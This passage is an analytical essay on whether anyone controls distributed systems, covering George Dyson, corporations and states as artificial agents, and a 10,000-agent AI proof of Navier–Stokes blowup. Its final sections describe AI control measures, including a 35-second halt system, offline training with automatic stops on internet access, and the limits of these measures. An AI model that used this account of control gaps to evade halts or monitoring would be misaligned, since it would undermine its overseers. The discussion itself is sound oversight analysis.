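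To support his distinction, Dyson had compared analog systems to a line, which contains infinitely many points and can be cut in half with each half still containing as many as the whole. He thought that even the smallest analog system likewise has "the full power of the continuum". Hillis answered that cutting a real analog signal in half doubles the noise relative to the signal. Neil Gershenfeld explained that the size of a signal's fluctuations multiplied by the power it consumes is a constant. Halving the fluctuations doubles the power, and a perfectly smooth signal would need unlimited power.

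Seth Lloyd said that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had resolved the question in the 1940s. Shannon proved that a noisy continuous channel with limited power and bandwidth can carry only a finite number of bits per second. The maximum rate is C = B log₂(1 + S/N), where B is the bandwidth and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times stronger than its noise can carry about 30,000 bits per second, which makes it, in Lloyd's phrase, "effectively digital".

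Dyson had no real answer to these points about noise, and he changed his argument. Nervous systems have no programming, he said, and people are "so obsessed that there has to be an algorithm". Hillis replied that this was a separate question. He thought people mixed up three different questions under the word "analog": whether quantities are continuous, whether a machine's structure resembles the thing it computes (as a map resembles the land), and whether its instructions are stored apart from its structure. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought the organisation of a system was what mattered.

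The critics seem to be right about continuous quantities. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are further evidence for the critics' view because they run on ordinary digital chips. The models also lend some support to Dyson's fallback position, since their abilities come from trained connections rather than rules a programmer wrote. His argument survives only as a point about organisation, which applies to digital machines as well.

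Even that point does not show that control is impossible. Dyson told the meeting that an analog control system has no program in which "you can change a bit here and get a different outcome". But the owner of the traffic map, one of Dyson's own examples of such a system, can make almost exactly that kind of change.

### *Analogia* and Dyson's remarks since 2020

*Analogia* sets the argument in a longer history. As Falk describes in *Tech Support* (2020), the book opens in 1716, when Leibniz, aged seventy, presented Peter the Great with three grand ideas, the first an expedition across Siberia to Kamchatka. In passages that Popova quotes, Dyson divides history into four epochs. In the first, people made tools by hand and nature stayed in control. The second brought machines that could make other machines, and the third brought digital codes that copied themselves. In the fourth, which Dyson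 thinks has begun, people are "still in the loop but no longer in control". They blame "the algorithm", or whoever controls it, without realising that no identifiable algorithm is in charge any more.

Dyson still writes about the composite mind he described in 1997, but he now looks for it in nature. He speculates that a killer whale's mind might belong to the pod as much as to any one animal. He lived for three years in a tree house, ninety-five feet up a Douglas fir, and wondered whether a forest might take centuries to form a thought.

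One historical episode in the book is hard to reconcile with the idea of networks that no one controls, because it involves a network that a government deliberately built to control people. The first high-speed wireless network in North America sent Morse code by reflected sunlight across 60,000 square miles. In 1886, the US Army used it to hunt the last free Apache, a group of 38 men, women and children.

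Dyson is less gloomy in *Analogia* than in *Childhood's End*. He writes that the fourth epoch returns people to the world of the first, where they lived among things they neither controlled nor fully understood. A reviewer for the Shepherd Express, a Milwaukee newspaper, thought he was saying this might be a good thing.

Dyson seems to have said little in public about large language models. In a podcast interview, Nathans & Roncast's *Sorry, Alan* (2023), he said that Turing, if he were alive, would tell people "you guys are nuts" for expecting real AI from "defined formal codes". Dyson didn't mention language models, and it isn't clear whether he would count a trained network as a formal code, since its arithmetic is formally defined but nobody wrote down its abilities in advance.

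The photographer Christopher Michel later visited Dyson and wrote the National Academies' profile *George Dyson*. In Michel's paraphrase, Dyson worries less about catastrophe than about "Good AI" that works so well that people gradually hand over their judgement and even their curiosity. The writer Om Malik quoted the passage and agreed with it in *George Dyson on AI* (May 2025), where he says he still likes to know the roads himself but doesn't mind a navigation system that tells him when he is going off course.

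The traffic example can show why habits like Malik's matter for control. So far, every driver has followed the map. Suppose some drivers know the roads and choose by the real journey times. If no more than 375 of the 1,000 follow the map, the false five minutes doesn't change the overall split, because the followers all take B and the others spread out until the real times match again, with 625 drivers on A and 375 on B. Above 375 followers, the split shifts toward B. At 500, the owner gets the full effect, even though half of the drivers are judging for themselves.

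## States, companies and teams of AI agents as artificial minds (2012 to 2026)

In the traffic example, the map's owner could move 125 drivers by changing one number. If the owner is a large company, it isn't obvious who has made that choice. Several writers think the company itself can decide, and that states and companies are artificial agents that people have lived with for centuries. Their arguments differ, but their conclusions are close to Dyson's. One of them, David Runciman, discusses and rejects Dyson's reading of Hobbes.

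### The company as an intelligent agent

In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Kuipers (2012) starts from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, which defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through actuators. A corporation easily meets this definition, since it gathers information, owns property, signs contracts and sues people.

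A thermostat also meets this definition, so Kuipers adds that an intelligent agent must hold knowledge and draw inferences from it. A corporation keeps some of its knowledge in databases and memos, but most of it is in the minds and skills of its employees, including their sense of how things are done there. It draws some inferences through fixed business procedures. In other cases, one person proposes a decision and others check it against the company's goals before anyone acts.

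How separate a company is from its people depends on its size. Kuipers concedes that a tiny firm is indistinguishable from whoever set it up. His example of a large company is Apple, which could not have fired its founder Steve Jobs in 1985 if the two had been the same agent. This shows that Apple was distinct from Jobs, but not that it was anything more than the managers who defeated him. Kuipers accepts that one can describe the episode as office politics, but he thinks the politics was also how the company made its decision, much as competing signals in a brain determine which neuron fires.

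Kuipers does not believe corporations have minds like ours. He thinks they are probably not conscious, and they have no conscience because they cannot feel shame or guilt. They also lack imagination, which at Apple had to come from people like Jobs. His argument supports the idea of collective intelligence, but not Dyson's idea of a composite mind.

Kuipers is closer to Dyson on evolution. Companies that fail to gather and protect wealth tend to disappear, so the survivors behave as if they were driven to survive, whether or not anyone designed them that way. He worries that people could end up like chickens or dairy cows, in no danger of extinction but under the control of another species. He thinks people can avoid this, partly because corporations exist only under laws that people made. He also argues that American law lets boards consider more than immediate profit. For example, a company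 with a lot of coastal property could justify spending money to address climate change.

### Who controls a corporation?

In 2019 Hillis made the stronger claim that corporations and states already have goals of their own, which none of their constituents control. Founders, shareholders, employees and customers have some influence, but the organisation does not serve any of them exactly. One of his examples is Facebook, which enabled conspiracy theorists to form groups although nobody at the company had decided that it should.

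Hillis also describes how employees lose influence. A clerk could once ignore a senseless or unkind company policy. Now the policy is often written into software, and the clerk can't solve the customer's problem even if he wants to. This is a believable account of how the people who apply a rule can lose control of it. But somebody wrote the rule into the software and can rewrite it, so the example shows control moving up within the company more clearly than it shows control disappearing.

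Hillis based his general claim on Ashby's law, which limits fine control of a system much more than the ability to stop it. A court, for example, can dissolve a company without knowing what each employee does. Hillis also did not think people were powerless, and he suggested learning to control corporations now, before trying to write rules for hypothetical superintelligent machines.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik replied that the historical record looks fairly good. She said that as corporations and modern states grew with industrialisation, people on average became healthier and had fewer accidents, and she saw no reason in principle why the goals of these institutions must conflict with those of individuals. Hillis answered that it depended on the balance of power, which he thought technology was shifting towards very large companies.

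Gopnik's evidence is a good argument against the claim that superhuman organisations must make people worse off. It is less relevant to control, which was Hillis's main subject, because people can be healthy and still be controlled.

Dyson added that large organisations extend over longer periods as well as greater distances, and that the survival of the species may depend on slow computing with a long memory, like that of the immune system. He also saw a danger: "You can have a dictator that lasts for a thousand years." Gopnik objected that some organisations seem to have a predictable lifespan however big they get.

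### Runciman's objection to Dyson

Gopnik had credited the argument about corporations and states to Runciman, the Cambridge political theorist who had disagreed with Skinner about what kind of person Hobbes's state is. Runciman (2023) sets out the argument at length in *The Handover*. People began to build modern states in the seventeenth century and modern corporations in the eighteenth and nineteenth. Both are artificial agents with superhuman powers, and both helped to make people richer and longer-lived but also brought world wars and colonial exploitation. Runciman calls this transformation "the First Singularity", borrowing futurists' term for a coming transformation by AI. He argues that states and corporations are AI's forerunners and also supplied the power that built it.

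Runciman considers the modern versions machine-like because they can be copied. Denmark and South Korea have little in common, yet similar institutions work in both, so the design cannot depend much on the people in them.

He quotes the passage in Dyson's 1997 book that calls Leviathan a "diffuse, distributed, artificial organism", and takes Dyson to mean that the state is something like an artificial neural network. "It's a nice idea, but it doesn't fit," he writes. Hobbes never describes the state as a thinking machine, any more than he believes a watch can think. Many people acting together are stronger than one, but Hobbes did not believe they were cleverer. If anything, he thought groups were stupider than their members, since crowds riot and parliaments encourage posturing. He also knew that a monarch might be a fool, and wanted a state that would work anyway.

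Runciman is right on the main point, but he goes slightly too far in saying that Hobbes nowhere gives the state an intelligence of its own. The artificial man does have a memory and a reason of sorts. Runciman also overstates how much the state resembles a machine when he writes that it can break down but is not subject to natural decay. Hobbes's Leviathan is mortal, which makes it a little closer to Dyson's organism than Runciman allows.

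Runciman calls what the state has "superagency". He separates acting from thinking, because groups can do either without the other. The slaves who hauled stones for the pyramids, for example, combined their strength but had no say in the plan. Hobbes's state acts on a scale that no person could, but its decisions are recognisably human.

This leads Runciman to ask, as Hobbes did, who acts for whom and who is responsible afterwards. Dyson is more interested in how intelligence can arise among parts that nobody rules, and he finds an answer in evolution. Runciman worries that if people forget how states and corporations differ from human beings, they risk "letting them off the hook". An injured person can sue a company, and voters can remove a government, but nobody can do either to a network that has no representative.

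Runciman suggests in his introduction that states could restrain AI, but he does not promise that they will. He expects states and corporations to fight over control of AI, and he says people will have to "pick sides" among artificial agents, choosing whichever gives them the best chance of remaining themselves. That agent might be a state. But he also suggests that states, corporations and AIs may have more in common with each other than with human beings, and could cooperate in ways that leave people out.

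### Ten thousand agents and one author

One of Runciman's examples of a group that thinks together is a team of mathematicians pooling their insights on a hard problem. In September 2026, OpenAI did this with AI agents. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased model, proved that the equations for three-dimensional fluid flow can break down. Under a smooth outside force, a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The official prize problem allows cases with or without an outside force, but as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out, most people who speak of the Navier–Stokes problem mean the case without one, which this proof does not cover.

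The mathematician Alexander Gamburd compared the result to Hobbes's frontispiece. The manuscript names "OpenAI" as its only author. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026) describes this author as an artificial person made of "ten thousand small reasoners, each with its back to the reader". He reports that the agents produced 166 pages in 88 hours, and that 616,000 lines of Lean certify the proof. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step. When he wrote, soon after the announcement, nobody had publicly said that a human had read the whole proof.

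OpenAI's account confirms the number of agents and the 88 hours. It adds that a different model, GPT-6 Astra, produced the Lean version in another 17 hours, so the whole job took about 105 hours. It gives neither the page count nor the line count. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) also gives 166 pages, but the figure of 616,000 lines comes from Gamburd's essay.

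OpenAI's staff did some of the organising. They chose the problems and told some groups of agents to look for a proof that the fluid always stays smooth and others to look for a breakdown. When about 100 agents solved a related problem in some 50 hours, staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Gamburd quotes Dan Roberts of OpenAI, who compared the researchers' role to "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups".

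The agents seem to have been much like the bees and other insects that Hobbes thought could do without government. They ran on the same model, pursued goals that others had set, and had no obvious reason to want credit. Their success is good evidence that a large group can coordinate when its members have no rival interests, but weak evidence about people.

It is also hard to tell how much of the ability was collective. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or fragments of text, while working on Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 agents had run throughout, each would have sent about 270 messages, or three an hour, and written about 48,000 tokens for every message. Each agent would then have worked mostly on its own, with occasional messages from the others. OpenAI reports no comparison with a single agent given the same total computing, which would be needed to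 separate the effect of the group from that of a better model.

The group also drew on human work. Gamburd writes that it started from the open literature, including the computer code of the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had solved related problems. The dates don't fit the claim about their code, because Alpöge and Buckmaster posted their proofs two days after the agents had finished, on the day before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before the pair released it, though it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models.

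The comparison with the frontispiece is weakest on authority. Hobbes's small figures authorise what the giant does, but on the manuscript the company is the author and the agents have authorised nothing. The agents are more like Hobbes's bridge, which can have a representative only because its owner appoints one. Gamburd makes part of this point when he writes that Hobbes's Leviathan "was made of men, who could withdraw their consent", whereas the new one is made of what people have written, which can't withdraw consent. Hobbes gave his subjects less freedom to withdraw than this suggests, but they did first have to agree or submit.

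### Who understood the proof?

Quanta Magazine reported that the check in Lean gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians told NPR that they believed the proof but had learned little from it. James Maynard of Oxford found it "very difficult to really extract any human understanding".

Gamburd thinks this could return mathematics to a kind of medieval faith. He recalls that Hobbes let the sovereign decide what counts as a miracle, and he proposes replacing "miracle" with "theorem" and "sovereign" with "certifier". If mathematicians accept proofs that nobody can follow, a theorem becomes whatever the certifier commands them to believe. This goes too far, because OpenAI published the code and anyone with a suitable computer can run the check again, which nobody could do with a miracle. Someone still has to read the statement of the theorem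 to make sure the computer checked the right one, but that takes much less work than reading the proof.

People have also begun to follow the argument itself. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, complete what they call a "readable and accessible account" of OpenAI's proof. The two mathematicians, who work at Fudan University in Shanghai, published *Part I* (2026) in September and the second part in November. They claim no original contribution. In outline, the construction goes as follows:

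1. Start with a swirling flow that shrinks towards a point and speeds up as time approaches 1. It does not quite satisfy the equations, because some transport of momentum is missing, and the missing amount grows without limit.
2. Add small, rapidly oscillating currents called pulses. The main flow first amplifies each pulse, and then viscosity damps it.
3. Choose the pulses so that the momentum they carry, on average, supplies what is missing.
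4. Correct the errors that the pulses introduce, then correct the smaller errors left by those corrections, and so on. What remains is a smooth outside force.

The fluid's speed is then at least a constant times (1 − t)^(−(1+δ)/2), where t is time and δ is a positive number below 1/200. Each time the remaining time, 1 − t, shrinks to a hundredth, this minimum speed rises slightly more than tenfold.

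Lei and Ren also changed some steps, which would be hard to do without understanding the argument. For example, they rebuild the pressure only once in each round of corrections, leaving out the intermediate rebuildings in OpenAI's manuscript. Gamburd's remark about human readers was fair when he made it but soon became outdated. He had distinguished between a proof that nobody has read and one that nobody could read, and he expected OpenAI's proof to be readable. He worries more about later proofs that no one could follow in a lifetime. Lei and Ren's work doesn't rule those out, and even in this case, the second half of the explanation came about two months after a proof that the agents had found in less than four days.

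### Stopping a group that nobody fully follows

People can stop a process without understanding it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also trains its most advanced models without an internet connection. A job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

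This is a clear exception to Dyson's claim that no one is at the controls. The order works because the jobs run on machines that one company controls, and whoever gives it does not need to know what 10,000 agents are thinking. It would not reach copies of a model on other people's computers or recall a proof that the company had already published.

In thirty-five seconds, agents working at the average rate of the Navier–Stokes work would write about 14 million tokens and send about 300 messages. This hardly matters for a group working on mathematics in isolation, but it could matter a good deal for agents that were moving money or attacking a computer network. In either case, a person or a monitor must first notice that something is wrong.

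Gamburd proposes a slower form of outside control. AI companies want mathematicians to recognise their results, so he thinks mathematicians should cooperate with whichever company respects their practices and withhold recognition from the others. He calls this the community's sword, after Hobbes's remark about covenants. He admits it would work only while at least two companies competed for that recognition. It also could not stop a model that was already running.

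The halt system can do that, but the order has to come from OpenAI, which is itself an artificial agent in Kuipers's sense. If the company has strong reasons to keep a job running, it makes no difference how quickly the system can halt it. Someone outside the company, most likely a state, would have to be able to compel it to use the system.
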